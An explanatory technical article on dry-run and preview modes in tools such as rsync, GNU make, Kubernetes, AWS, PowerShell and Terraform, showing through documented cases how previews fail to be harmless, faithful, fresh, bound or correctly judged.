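# Preview and dry-run modes for automated systems: what they guarantee and how they fail

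## What a preview is and the five conditions it depends on

A preview is a description of what an automated action would do, available before the action takes lasting effect so that a person or another program can stop it. Programmers build previews into file-copying commands, build tools, databases, software that manages cloud servers, cryptocurrency wallets and, more recently, AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools). The argument for trusting a preview is that somebody can refuse the action if the preview shows it would cause damage. This argument depends on five conditions, any one of which can fail while the other four hold.

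### Action, effect, preview, dry run

An *action* is a command, request or change that an automated system proposes to carry out. An *effect* is a difference the action makes to files, data, services, money or people. A *preview* is any statement, from any source, of an action's effects that comes before the action takes lasting effect. A *dry run* is a preview made by the same tool that would carry out the action, by going through its own steps and withholding the changes.

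The usual command-line switch for a dry run is `--dry-run`, or `-n` for short. clig.dev's *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, a style guide for command-line tools, defines it as describing the changes that would occur if the command ran. The guide recommends a dry run for moderately dangerous operations, such as deleting a directory or making a bulk change that is hard to undo. Chromite's *CLI Guidelines*, the rules for ChromiumOS developers, are stricter about side effects, requiring a dry run to be harmless and repeatable any number of times. It may contact network services or do heavy computation, as long as it changes nothing.

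clig.dev calls for a preview of the changes a tool would make, while Chromite calls for the actions it would have taken, often in the form "Would have run command: git push ...". A list of actions is easier to print than a list of effects, but the reader then has to work out the effects alone, and "git push" doesn't show what the push would overwrite.

In a 2026 blog post, the software developer Henrik Warne describes a typical dry run, for a program that generates business reports, uploads them to a file server and sends notification mails. The dry run prints which reports the program would generate and which files it would move or upload, and it logs on to the server to list the files waiting there. Warne used it almost every day as a quick check that the configuration was right and everything was accessible. It adds some clutter to the code, because every major phase has to test whether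 the dry-run flag is on. The dry run also never calls the code that writes the reports, so it can show that a report is due but not that its contents will be correct.

### Where the term comes from

The term "dry run" probably comes from American fire companies, which in the 1880s held races at tournaments to pull a hose cart to a hydrant and connect the hose. The Wordorigins.org entry *dry run* (2023) reproduces a notice of a "wet run" from Tacoma in September 1886 and one of a "dry run" from Watertown, New York, in June 1887. In a dry run, the team connected the hose and got it ready for water but did not pump any.

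These notices settle what firemen meant by "dry run", but how it came to mean a rehearsal is less certain, because a dry run in 1887 was a contest in its own right. The rehearsal sense appears in print only about fifty years later, in the US Army; the oldest example in World Wide Words' *Dry run* dates from August 1941. The fire-company theory goes back to a mailing-list post by Wilson (2004), *"Dry run" etymology (speculative)*, which guessed that firemen also used the term outside competitions but gave no example. A draftee writing in the journal *American Speech* in 1942 knew "dry run" as a semi-official term for practice firing without ammunition, which soldiers could perhaps have coined independently. Still, the other theories are weaker. One derives the phrase from "dry run" meaning a waterless creek, which is hard to connect to a rehearsal. Another credits bootleggers scouting their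 routes, but the phrase is older than Prohibition.

### A worked example

Suppose that Ana keeps her photographs in a folder called `photos` on a laptop and copies them every month to a backup disk. The disk holds last month's copy, in `/backup/photos`. It also holds `/backup/letters`, the only copy of some family letters. For the copying she uses rsync, a program that brings one folder into line with another by sending only the differences. With the option `--delete`, rsync also removes files from the destination that the source no longer has, so that photographs Ana has thrown away disappear from the backup too. She types:

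`rsync -ai --delete photos/ /backup/`

The slash after `photos` is a mistake. In rsync's syntax a trailing slash means "the contents of this folder" and no slash means "this folder, by name". Ana's command therefore makes the whole backup disk match the contents of `photos`. The letters are not among the photographs, so rsync would delete them. If she first adds `-n`, rsync changes nothing and prints a list along these lines:

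```
*deleting   photos/lake.jpg
*deleting   photos/
*deleting   letters/grandmother.pdf
*deleting   letters/
>f+++++++++ lake.jpg
```

Ana notices the letters, removes the slash and tries again. The rsync manual calls `--delete` dangerous if used incorrectly and advises a dry run first to see which files would be deleted. It also says that the itemized list of changes is supposed to be identical on a dry run and a real run that follows, barring "intentional trickery" and failed system calls (requests to the operating system). Any other difference is a bug. This promise does not cover statistics such as the number of bytes sent, because a dry run transfers no file data.

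### How a preview differs from other safeguards

Five other safeguards resemble previews, and people sometimes use them as substitutes. They differ in what Ana would learn, when she would learn it, and what she would risk in the meantime.

| Safeguard | What it tells Ana | When | What stays at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Which files this command would change on her real disk | Before the action | Whatever the preview omits or gets wrong |
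| Syntax validation | Whether the command is well formed | Before | Everything, since her mistaken command is valid |
| Test in a separate environment | How the command behaves on other data, such as two dummy folders | Before | Anything on the real disk that the dummy folders lack |
| Release to a few machines first | What the command really does to the first few disks | After a small real run | The data on those disks |
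| Sandbox | Little, apart from which forbidden steps the command attempted | During the action | Everything the sandbox lets the command touch |
| Undo | What the command did | After the action | Whatever nobody can restore or call back |

Syntax validation is the easiest of these to mistake for a preview, because both are quick and neither changes anything. Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, offers them as separate options. KodeKloud's *Verifying Playbooks* describes a syntax check that catches errors in how a script is written. Ansible's *Check Mode ("Dry Run")* describes a mode that reports what the script would change on the actual servers, and only that report could have saved the letters.

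A test in a separate environment is a preview when the environment is an up-to-date copy of the real system, an approach covered in a later section. With dummy data, it tests the command in general. For example, Ana could try her command on two invented folders, see the photographs arrive, and conclude that it works.

Canarying means releasing a change to a few machines first. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, then evaluating it. This gives better evidence than any preview can, because the effects are real, but any harm to those first machines is real too. That risk is tolerable when the machine is one web server among thousands, but canarying doesn't help someone who has only one disk.

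A sandbox confines a running program to certain files or services. If Ana ran rsync under an account without permission to alter `letters`, the deletion would fail, even if nobody had foreseen it. Numerical caps also limit a program as it runs. With `--max-delete=10`, rsync stops deleting and prints a warning only after it has deleted ten files.

Undo repairs mistakes after they happen. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail store whose operators could recover from their own errors and from software faults. It logs days or weeks of user activity and replays that activity on the repaired system. However, people outside the system may already have seen the effects of a mistake. They cannot unread a message, so the software has to track such inconsistencies and, in Brown and Patterson's word, compensate for them. A preview avoids this problem if someone acts on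 it in time.

### The argument and its five conditions

The argument for previews can be stated as five premises and a conclusion. The reviewer is the person or program that decides whether the action runs.

1. *Harmless*: making the preview changes nothing.
2. *Faithful*: the preview shows all the effects the action would have in the state examined, and no others.
3. *Fresh*: the state the preview relied on is still the same when the action runs.
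4. *Bound*: the action that runs is exactly the action in the preview.
5. *Judged*: the reviewer understands the preview and refuses it if the effects are harmful.

Therefore, no harmful action goes ahead.

The reasoning is valid, but it covers only actions that are previewed. If an action would do harm, a faithful preview shows that harm. If the preview is also fresh and bound, the harm it shows is the harm that would occur. A reviewer who judges the preview correctly refuses the action, and because the preview itself was harmless, no harm has been done. The five conditions are sufficient to prevent the harm but not necessary, since a stale preview may happen to be right and a confused reviewer may refuse for a bad reason.

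Ana's backup can go wrong through each condition separately, and rsync's own history supplies real cases for some of them.

**Harmless.** Suppose the backup disk is on an rsync server. The server's administrator can set commands to run before and after each transfer, for example to mount a disk or decrypt data (*rsyncd.conf(5)*). These commands can also run during a dry run. In *Cleanest way to find out if it was a --dry-run*, Gradwell (2014) found that a pre-transfer script on the receiving side could recognise a dry run only by searching the options passed to it for the letter "n". Davison (2014), the rsync maintainer, replied that the search also had to skip certain other options, whose values might contain an "n". If the administrator's script deletes old backups to make room and doesn't check for a dry run, Ana's dry run will delete data.

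**Faithful.** Another rsync option, `--remove-source-files`, deletes files from the source once the destination has them. In 2021 an Ubuntu user showed that a dry run with this option could print nothing even though the real run, with the same options, removed a file. Legovini (2021), in *rsync conceals file deletions from reporting...*, reproduced the fault for Ubuntu and agreed that it was a bug, but wanted rsync's own developers to fix it. A day later, Gupta (2021) marked the same bug report "Won't Fix" for Ubuntu. An older case involved `--delete` itself. Davison (2004), in *bad behaviour of "dry run" -n option*, acknowledged that a dry run had failed to mention a symbolic link (a pointer to another folder) that the real run would delete.

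The words "and no others" rule out the opposite error, in which a preview lists changes that the real run would not make. A user reported to rsync's bug tracker that a command was going to wipe an entire parent directory. The developers replied that the real run would have deleted none of it; the dry run in version 2.6.3 listed files that were in no danger. Such false alarms do no direct damage, and the argument doesn't strictly need the clause. But a reviewer who has seen several of them has a reason to dismiss the next warning.

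A preview is **fresh** if neither the source nor the backup has changed since it ran. Ana corrects the slash, runs the dry run at noon and sees no unwanted deletions. At one o'clock her brother saves a scanned passport in `/backup/photos`. At two she runs the real command, and rsync deletes the scan because it isn't on the laptop. The source can change too. If `photos` is on an external drive that is disconnected by two o'clock, rsync may find an empty folder and delete the whole backup to match. rsync suspends deletions when it encounters read errors at the source, but it doesn't treat an empty folder as an error.

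**Bound.** Ana's dry run was for `photos`. For the real run, she retypes the command and lets the shell (the program that interprets what she types) complete the folder's name, which in many shells adds a slash at the end. The command she runs is then different from the one she approved. An ordinary rsync dry run doesn't save a plan for the real run to follow, so the real run works out what to do from what she typed the second time. Some other tools avoid this problem. Terraform, an infrastructure tool, can save a plan and later carry out that same plan. Even retyping the command exactly is not always enough, because the shell expands a wildcard such as `*.jpg` into a list of files before rsync starts, so the same typed line can produce a different command each time.

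The preview must also be **judged** correctly. Suppose the list is accurate and current but 4,000 lines long, and four of those lines begin with `*deleting`. Ana might miss them because she reads only the last screenful, or she might see them and mistake `letters/` for a folder she has already copied elsewhere. The format doesn't help much, because each line opens with an eleven-character code that rsync's developers call "cryptic". A program could count the `*deleting` lines however long the list was, but the count would not show that the letters exist nowhere else.

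### An illustrative calculation

Small weaknesses in the conditions add up. Suppose that the faithful, fresh, bound and judged conditions each hold for 95% of harmful actions, and that they hold or fail independently of one another. All four then hold for

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or about 81% of harmful actions. The preview stops those, and up to 19 in every 100 go ahead. The harmless condition is not in the product because it concerns damage done by the preview itself, not whether the preview stops the action. The 95% is not a measurement of any tool. It is there to show that four conditions which each look respectable can make a rather leaky safeguard.

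The assumption of independence is doubtful. A large, complicated change is more likely to include steps that the tool cannot simulate. Its preview is also longer, which makes it easier to misread and slower to review, leaving more time for the state to change. Failures would therefore tend to affect the same actions. If they coincided completely, the preview would stop 95% of harmful actions; if no two ever affected the same action, it would stop 80%. Overlap therefore increases the share of harmful actions that the preview stops, but those it misses tend to be the large ones, where mistakes probably do the most harm.

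Meeting some of the conditions can also make others harder to meet. An hour of careful reading makes good judgement more likely, but it also makes the preview more likely to be out of date. If a tool's previews have long been faithful, its users may stop reading them. And if somebody is choosing actions to get past the preview, an average over harmful actions means little, since that person needs only one condition that fails reliably. rsync's developers exclude "intentional trickery" from their promise, which is reasonable for a backup tool, but a reviewer facing a hostile action cannot exclude it.

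## Dry-run flags: what they skip and what still runs

A dry-run flag usually works through a branch inside the program. The program reads its input and works out what to do exactly as in a real run, but before each write it checks whether the flag is on. In simplified form, the part of rsync that threatened Ana's letters could look like this:

```
for each file in the destination:
    if the source has no such file:
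        print "*deleting", file
        if not dry_run:
            delete file
```

The preview is harmless only if the program checks the dry-run flag before every write. If a programmer adds another kind of write and forgets the check, the dry run performs that write for real. Skipping writes also causes a problem, because every later step runs on a disk without the changes a real run would already have made.

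Programmers put the dry-run check in different places. Warne put it around whole phases of the reporting program. Marquette, in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, an article on Microsoft's command shell PowerShell, recommends putting it as close to the change as possible, inside the loop if there is one. The setup and validation code then still runs, and the user sees any errors. This approach needs more checks, so it is easier to forget one.

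### Why `make -n` still runs commands

GNU make is a build tool. Its input, a makefile, lists targets (usually files to produce), what each target depends on, and the shell commands that produce it, called a recipe. Make runs the recipes of targets that are out of date. With `-n`, it prints those commands instead. But according to manpagez's *Instead of Executing Recipes*, a copy of a page from the make manual, make still runs recipe lines that begin with `+`, lines that contain `$(MAKE)`, and any recipe needed to update an included makefile (a file of rules that the main makefile reads in).

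A makefile author adds `+` to a line to make it run even under `-n`. The rule about `$(MAKE)`, which stands for the make program itself, exists because large projects often have one makefile per directory, and the top one starts a separate make for each. If `-n` held these lines back, the preview would show that a second make was due to start but not what it would do. Make therefore runs the line and passes `-n` to the second make, which prints its own recipes (manpagez's *How the 'MAKE' Variable Works*). The convention isn't unique to GNU. SCO's *Recursive makefiles* (2005) describes it for a commercial Unix, where it serves the same purpose.

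This works well if the line does nothing except start the second make. But make runs the entire line, as in this makefile:

```
.PHONY: release clean
release: clean
	$(MAKE) -C docs && rm -rf drafts
clean:
	rm -f *.o
```

Suppose somebody types `make -n release`, and `docs` has a working makefile. Make prints `rm -f *.o` without running it, then prints the line with `$(MAKE)` and runs it despite the `-n`. The second make, in `docs`, receives the `-n` and only prints its commands. It finishes without an error, so the shell runs the command after `&&`, which deletes the `drafts` folder. The output doesn't show which of the two lines ran.

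In 2010 a user posted an even shorter case, in which a dry run deleted and recreated a file because the line containing those commands also echoed the text `$(MAKE)`. Smith (2010), make's maintainer, replied in *-n option not working under selected circumstances* that the makefile was wrong, since the manual says make runs lines containing `$(MAKE)` even in a dry run.

Make updates included makefiles for a different reason. An out-of-date makefile would give the wrong output for everything else, so make updates it for real, reads it again, and then previews the rest. According to GNU's manual, the user can prevent this update by naming the makefile as a target too, as in `make -f mfile -n mfile foo`. Make then leaves `mfile` unchanged, but it previews `foo` from the old contents of `mfile`, so the preview may be wrong. In *dry-run (-n) has no effect with include file generation*, Dorey (2008)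 told a surprised user that the default, which favours an accurate preview over one that changes nothing, is more useful to more people.

The longest argument over the rule began in 2022 with a line that started a second make and piped its output into a log file. In a dry run, make skipped the ordinary recipe that created the log folder but still ran the line with the pipe. The logging command failed because the folder didn't exist, an example of a later step depending on a write that the dry run had skipped. Sumegi (2022), in *GNU Make bug report*, complained that this caused false failures in release checks that relied on `-n`.

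Dorey (2022), in *GNU Make bug report*, pointed out that make would have to parse the shell command to run only the part of the line that starts the second make, and that the user may have told make to use something other than an ordinary shell, such as Perl. Sumegi then suggested a special function for starting another make, so that nothing else on the line could run. Smith (2022), in *GNU Make bug report*, answered that people want to do complicated things around such a call and need the full power of the shell, while a line with nothing else on it already behaves correctly. Smith thought that make could do no better and that makefile writers have to write recipes that tolerate `-n`. They can do so by testing make's list of options for the letter "n", much as the rsync administrators in the previous section had to. Smith did agree to add a short warning to the manual page, since a command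 that runs under `-n` could have "unexpected or even unpleasant consequences".

Smith is right that make can't safely cut a shell command in two, but a stricter flag could print all these lines and run none of them. The preview would be shorter, and its recipes would be harmless. A user had asked for a "guaranteed real dry run" years earlier, and Dorey (2009), in *make --guaranteed-real-dry-run*, objected that it would ignore the wishes of the makefile's author. That is a good objection when the author is a colleague, but someone reading a stranger's makefile is worried about what its author wants, and a single `+` is enough to make `make -n` run any command. Dorey also noted that `-n` covers only recipes, so commands in variable assignments still run.

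Jacobson (2021), in *Document nested -n bomb diffusion*, asked for the manual either to explain how to guarantee that `-n` applies at every level of nesting or to say that this can't be guaranteed. Jacobson suggested writing plain `make` instead of `$(MAKE)`. Under `-n`, make then only prints the line, like any other, and the user has to ask for the inner targets separately to see them.

### One Kubernetes request, step by step

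Kubernetes runs programs in containers (isolated packages of a program and the files it needs) across a group of machines called a cluster. Users send a description of what they want, such as three copies of a web server, to a central program called the API server, which stores it. Other programs, called controllers, watch the stored descriptions and carry them out.

A developer who wants to preview a new web server types `kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f web.yaml`, where `kubectl` is the command-line client and `web.yaml` holds the description. The request then goes through these steps:

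1. `kubectl` sends the description to the API server with the parameter `dryRun=All`.
2. The API server checks the developer's permissions. It requires the same permission as for the real request, so people who may not make a change can't preview it this way either.
3. It fills in missing fields with default values. If the object already exists, it also merges the new description into the stored one.
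4. It passes the object through admission controllers, which may alter it. Some are built into the API server. Others are webhooks, separate programs that the API server calls over the network.
5. It validates the altered object, and further admission controllers accept or reject it.
6. The storage layer receives the object, sees that this is a dry run and reports success without saving anything.
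7. The API server returns the object that it would have stored.

According to Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* (2018), a dry run should return a response as close as possible to the real one, including errors. For example, a dry run that tries to create an existing object fails with the usual `AlreadyExists` error. Some values, including the object's unique identifier and the network addresses assigned to services, differ because the API server generates them anew each time. The current Kubernetes documentation warns users not to rely on these values. The `kubectl diff` command compares the object returned by the dry run with the one now running and shows only the differences.

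Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run will neither save the object nor have any other side effect. This is a much stronger guarantee than make's, and the design makes it easier to keep. The API server does nearly all its writing in step 6, so one check there replaces many scattered through the code. The main exception is step 4. One built-in admission controller enforces quotas by deducting each request from an allowance, so without changes, dry runs would have used up the allowance. The developers had to check all the built-in controllers and change the ones with side effects.

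Kubernetes' developers don't write the webhooks that its API server calls, and the server can't detect a webhook's side effects, such as adding every new web server to a company's inventory. Kubernetes therefore requires the author of each webhook to declare whether it has any. `None` means that it has none, and `NoneOnDryRun` means that it has some but skips them when a request is marked as a dry run. If a dry run would reach a webhook with neither declaration, the API server rejects the whole request without calling the webhook. This prevents accidental side effects but leaves the user without a preview. The API server can't verify the declarations, so if an author carelessly writes `None` on a webhook that sends mail, a dry run will send the mail.

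Since the API server doesn't store the object, the controllers never receive it, so they don't create containers, assign them to machines or start them. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from a project that builds on Kubernetes, adds that a dry run doesn't contact external systems, so it never looks up the container image. A description with a misspelled image name can therefore pass, and so can one that requests more memory than any machine in the cluster has. The preview shows only the database entry. If a developer previews a change from three web servers to none, the dry run returns an object with a zero in it, and the developer has to know that the controllers will shut down the site when the change is applied.

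`kubectl` also has an older, weaker version, now written `--dry-run=client`. It prints the object that `kubectl` would send, but doesn't send it. Steps 2 to 7 never happen, so the developer doesn't see the defaults, the changes made by webhooks, or errors that only the server can detect. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* gives the example of names for custom resources (object types that users add), which only the server validates. For years plain `--dry-run` meant the client version. The developers eventually decided to make users choose between `client` and `server`, because people had trouble finding the server version even though it was often the one they expected. The client version still needs access to the cluster, as one Kubernetes user learned when trying to check proposed changes on a machine without credentials for it.

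The guarantee that a dry run changes nothing has failed at least once in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. A user ran a delete command with `--dry-run=server` on an image tag (a named pointer to a container image), and the server deleted the tag anyway. The same option left a secret, another type of object, in place, so a user who had tested it on other objects first could reasonably have trusted it. Image tags probably had their own storage code, which ignored the flag. Red Hat's bug tracker holds several successive copies of the report.

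### Other tools, other meanings

Amazon's EC2, a service that rents out virtual servers, has a `DryRun` parameter that tests only permission. According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, the call completes the authorization check but not the operation. If a user asks to terminate a server, EC2 returns `DryRunOperation` if the user has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. Both are returned as errors, which is confusing at first because `DryRunOperation` means the check succeeded. Neither includes information about the server's disks or who is using it. Someone used to rsync could read `DryRunOperation` as "this is safe", when it means only that the user's permissions allow the operation, even if it would do harm.

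Other AWS services use the name more broadly. In Key Management Service, which holds encryption keys, `DryRun` also checks that the request's parameters are correct (AWS's *Testing your permissions*). AWS bills these calls at the normal rate, logs them, and counts them against the same quota as real ones, so a script that previews thousands of operations can use up the quota that real requests need. The script changes no keys, but it isn't harmless under the strict definition, because spending money and using service capacity are also effects. In September 2026 Amazon added `DryRun` to Kinesis, its service for streams of data. According to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026), the parameter there checks, without reading or writing any data, whether a request would succeed.

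PowerShell has a common switch, `-WhatIf`, but each command has to implement it. The programmer declares support for the switch and then calls a function named `ShouldProcess` before each change. With `-WhatIf` on, the function prints a description of the change and returns "false", and the command skips the change. PowerShell accepts the switch if a command only declares support, and vexx32 (2018), in *Implementing ShouldProcess For Your Functions*, warns of commands that do this and never call the function. A user can then run `Remove-Thing -WhatIf`, get no error, and still delete the item.

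A command that only calls other commands can legitimately declare support for `-WhatIf` without calling `ShouldProcess`, because it normally passes the setting on to them. But the setting doesn't carry over when one script module (a package of shared PowerShell code written as a script) calls a function in another. Marquette calls this "very dangerous", because two modules can each handle `-WhatIf` correctly alone but make real changes when one calls the other. Testing each module separately won't reveal the fault. The article's advice is to pass the setting explicitly in every call and never rely on inheritance between script modules.

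Every tool of this sort needs a rule for parts it knows nothing about. Kubernetes refuses to run a dry run through an undeclared webhook. MetaCPAN's *Claude::Agent::DryRun*, a 2026 add-on for building AI agents in the programming language Perl, has the opposite default. It blocks the agent's standard tools for writing and editing files, shows what they would have done, and lets the reading tools run as normal. But it also lets through custom tools that the user has connected to the agent, on the grounds that it can't tell automatically whether they write anything. An agent with a custom tool for deleting customer records would delete them in a dry run unless the user had listed the tool by name. The documentation warns in capitals that the mode is "not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox for anything critical. The permissive default at least keeps the dry run going, since an agent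 that can't use its tools soon has nothing to preview. (Agents' plan modes, which a later section covers, have to set a similar rule.)

Rsync's manual is unusually exact compared with those of these tools. Its promise about the itemized list gives users something definite to check, and it also names exceptions. Besides the byte counts, these include the progress display, which does nothing in a dry run, and the "speedup" figure (how much work rsync saved by not copying everything), which is calculated as though no file had needed copying. In 2007, one developer wanted to drop the speedup figure from dry runs, and a user objected that scripts reading rsync's output would then have to handle two formats. McCutchen (2007), in *Rsync shouldn't display a meaningless speedup on a dry run*, replied that this would be "far from the first difference" between dry-run and real output, and offered a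 rewritten manual entry that named the meaningless statistics.

### Keeping the two paths alike

A dry-run flag gives a program two routes through the same code, and any later change can update one and miss the other. If someone adds a deletion without checking the flag, the dry run will perform it. If they check the flag but forget to print the deletion, the dry run is still harmless, but its preview is incomplete. This second mistake is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong until somebody relies on the preview. A Red Hat bug report describes a similar problem in Kubernetes. When users moved an existing object from client-side to server-side updating, the dry run still showed fields that the real run would remove.

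Tests can catch both mistakes. GNU make's test suite for `-n` begins with a makefile in which `final` depends on `intermediate`, which depends on `orig`. The test runs make for real and checks that it prints two commands, then runs it with `-n` and checks for the same two. The second run also needs the option `-W orig`, which tells make to act as though `orig` had just changed. Otherwise make would find everything up to date after the real run and have no commands to print. Any such comparison has to restore the system's starting state or imitate it, which is easy with three small files but much harder with a live cluster.

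Another test deletes two files, runs make with `-n` and fails if either file has come back. A third confirms that `-n` still applies when one make starts another that has to rebuild an included makefile. Here the dry run does create the included file, as the manual warns, and the script's last line deletes it.

Comparing the printed output of a dry run and a real run is not enough, because both can omit the same deletion and the test will still pass. A thorough test would compare the dry run's list with the files that the real run changed, and check that the dry run changed none. It would do this for every type of object the tool handles. The Kubernetes developers planned tests for each type they knew of, but these couldn't cover types that other companies would add, such as OpenShift's image tags.

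Some programmers avoid the second route. A reader of Warne's post described writing programs that print file-system commands instead of running them. If the list looks right, the programmer feeds it to the shell. Because the shell runs the same text that was previewed, a later change to the program can't make the preview and the action differ. Terraform's saved plans use a similar idea. The drawback is that the program has to write the whole list before any command runs, so it can't adapt to the results of earlier commands.

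## Plans computed from a record of the system

Terraform also writes out its whole list of changes before it starts, but it can leave blanks for values that only a later step will supply. Companies use it to manage the servers, networks and databases they rent from cloud services. The user describes the wanted objects in text files, and Terraform works out which ones to create, change or delete. This approach is called "infrastructure as code".

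A Kubernetes dry run passes a request through most of its real steps. Terraform instead calculates what the cloud service would do with the request, without sending it. The preview is therefore accurate only if Terraform's record of the system is right and its calculation matches the service's real behaviour.

### From configuration to plan

A plan starts from two descriptions. The *configuration* is the text that the user wrote. The *state* is Terraform's own record of the objects it manages, saved at the end of the previous run. People may have changed those objects since then by other means, such as the cloud service's website, so Terraform checks its record first. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a manual page from the company that develops Terraform, the default procedure has three steps:

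1. Read the live objects that the state lists and bring the record up to date (a refresh).
2. Compare the configuration with the updated record.
3. Propose the changes that would make the live objects match the configuration.

Suppose the configuration specifies a small server, and a colleague has enlarged it by hand. A change like this, made outside the tool that keeps the record, is called drift. Terraform detects the larger size when it refreshes the record, and the plan proposes to shrink the server. The option `-refresh=false` saves time by skipping the refresh, but Terraform would then compare the configuration with a record that still lists the server as small, and find nothing to change. HashiCorp warns that this option can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan.

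Terraform's core contains no logic for any particular cloud. Plugins called providers, usually one for each service, read the objects, predict the changes and carry them out. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, which sets the rules for provider developers, describes even a full refresh as "best effort". Some attributes are write-only, such as a password that a service accepts but never returns, and a service may have new features that the provider can't query. The refresh also covers only objects already in the state. If someone creates a second server by hand, the plan won't show it.

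### The provider contract

HashiCorp's rules compare four descriptions of the same object:

1. The *prior state* is the provider's description of the live object at the most recent read.
2. The *initial planned state* is the provider's prediction of the object after the change, made before the user approves the plan.
3. The *final planned state* is a second prediction, made after approval, once Terraform has finished changing everything that the object depends on.
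4. The *new state* describes the object after the change. Terraform saves it as the record for the next run.

Unknown values can appear in the two planned states but not in the prior state or the new state. They mark parts of the plan that stay undecided until Terraform carries out the change, and Terraform prints them as `(known after apply)`.

If the user set an attribute in the configuration, the provider must plan exactly that value, though it may keep the old value if the difference has no practical effect, such as extra spaces in a block of text. If the user left the attribute unset and the provider is allowed to choose, it may plan any value of the right type or mark the value as unknown. A value known in the initial planned state must stay the same in the final planned state, and a value known in the final planned state must stay the same in the new state. An unknown value may become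 anything of the right type.

For example, Ana decides to put her photographs on a website. Her configuration describes a server, `web`, and an entry in the internet's address book, `www`, which points visitors to it. The entry has two attributes. Ana sets `address` to whatever address `web` receives, which the cloud service will choose. She leaves `ttl` unset (the number of seconds for which other computers may remember the entry), and the provider fills in its default of 300. If all goes well, the values develop like this:

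| Description of `www` | `ttl` | `address` |
|---|---|---|
| Prior state | No entry yet | No entry yet |
| Initial planned state | 300 | Unknown |
| Final planned state | 300 | 203.0.113.7 |
| New state | 300 | 203.0.113.7 |

Ana sees and approves only the initial planned state. Terraform then creates the server, gets its address and calls the provider to plan `www` again. If a bug makes the provider plan a `ttl` of 60 this time, Terraform compares it with the 300 that Ana approved and stops with the error "Provider produced inconsistent final plan". Terraform hasn't created the entry, but the server is already running and Ana is paying for it.

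Suppose that both plans agree on 300, but the address-book service has a minimum of 600 and silently stores that instead. The provider reports 600 in the new state, and Terraform stops with "Provider produced inconsistent result after apply". This check runs only after the change, so the entry already exists with the wrong value, and Terraform doesn't undo it. With a `ttl` this hardly matters, but the same would happen with a setting that controls who can read a database.

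The contract protects the unknown `address` much less, because it allows Terraform to fill in any text, including the address of a server that Ana's firewall doesn't cover. A reviewer who approves an unknown value in effect approves every value of that type. A provider could satisfy much of the contract by marking everything it is free to choose as unknown. Its plans would then rarely be wrong, but the reviewer would learn very little from them.

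HashiCorp says the purpose of the planning step is to "predict the approximate effect" of the change. This is weaker than rsync's promise of an identical list, but rsync's developers control the program that does the deleting, while a provider's author has to predict how somebody else's service will behave. For historical reasons, Terraform also lets providers built with its original development kit break some of its rules without raising the usual errors, though this often causes other errors later.

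The second error can also appear when the cloud has carried out the plan exactly. A HashiCorp support article describes a case in which Terraform created a network rule, tried to read it back and reported "Root resource was present, but now absent". Large cloud services often confirm a request before the new object is visible everywhere, so Terraform tried to read the rule too early. The rule may well exist, but it can be missing from Terraform's record, in which case the next plan would propose to create it again. HashiCorp advises users to import the object into the state, or to delete it by hand and start over.

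### Changes that never happen

A plan can list changes that the real run doesn't make. One common cause is a data source, a part of the configuration that looks something up without changing it. If the user declares that a data source depends on an object, and that object is about to change, Terraform postpones the lookup until after the change. Anything that uses the result then has an unknown value in the plan, and Terraform lists it as a probable update. In an example from HashiCorp's support pages, the plan lists two changes but the run makes only one, because the lookup returns the same text as before.

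Terraform's behaviour here is cautious, since it can't rule out the second change, but the preview still isn't strictly faithful. HashiCorp recommends removing the explicit dependency where possible, so that Terraform works out from the attributes which objects depend on which.

Formatting causes other false changes. A cloud service may store and return the user's text with different spacing, so the provider has to check whether the two versions mean the same thing. If they do, the contract requires the provider to report the user's original text; otherwise, it must report the drift. A check that is too lenient hides real drift, while one that is too strict shows a change on every run even though nobody has changed anything, which teaches reviewers to skim.

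### Changes that fail or do more than the plan shows

The more dangerous error is a plan that shows no problem when the change would fail. A plan for ten servers can pass in an account whose quota allows five, because the provider usually doesn't count the servers against the quota. Plans can also miss violations of many rules that only the cloud service enforces. For example, Microsoft Azure requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. If a plan puts them in different regions, each description is correct by itself, and the fault appears when Azure receives the request to combine them.

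Write-only attributes cause a less visible failure. If somebody changes a database password through the service's website, Terraform can't read the new one, so the plan reports no changes even though the password in the configuration no longer works.

A change can also succeed and do more than the plan listed. Suppose Ana keeps 4,000 photographs in a bucket (a storage folder in Amazon's cloud), which she created with Terraform and filled by other means. The state records the bucket but not the photographs. If she earlier set the option `force_destroy` and now removes the bucket from her configuration, the plan shows "1 to destroy" because it counts only objects in the state. Terraform then deletes the bucket and everything in it.

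Failures can do harm by leaving a system half changed. For example, two networks with overlapping address ranges may both deploy successfully, and the error appears only when Terraform tries to connect them. Azure doesn't allow most direct changes to a network's address range, so the user has to delete and recreate both networks along with everything inside them.

### How many faults get past the checks

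*Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes Zodiac, a tool built to discover such hidden rules for Azure. Zodiac searched about 6,000 Terraform projects for patterns, such as a machine and its network card always sharing a region. To test a suspected rule, it tried to deploy one program that obeyed the rule and a very similar one that broke it. It kept the rule if the first program deployed and the second failed. After 29 rules that had passed this test by accident were removed, 510 remained.

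The researchers then took about 500 of the rule-breaking programs and ran `terraform validate`, which checks a configuration against the provider's description of valid attributes. It flagged 11.74% of them, mostly for unrelated syntax problems, and found the fault that mattered in only about 4%. Validation is a weaker check than a plan, so this number alone doesn't show what a plan would miss. The stages at which the rule-breaking programs failed are more informative:

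| Stage | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The provider's own checks | 9.00% |
| Comparison with the cloud before creating anything | 5.84% |
| Sending the creation request | 74.94% |
| Waiting for the cloud to finish | 7.79% |
| After apparent success, when the result didn't match | 2.43% |

About 85% of the failures appeared only after Terraform had sent a request. Terraform makes a plan before every real run, so these programs had evidently passed the planning step. The last row covers few failures, but they are worrying because the deployment reported no error. Typically, one new object had overridden another.

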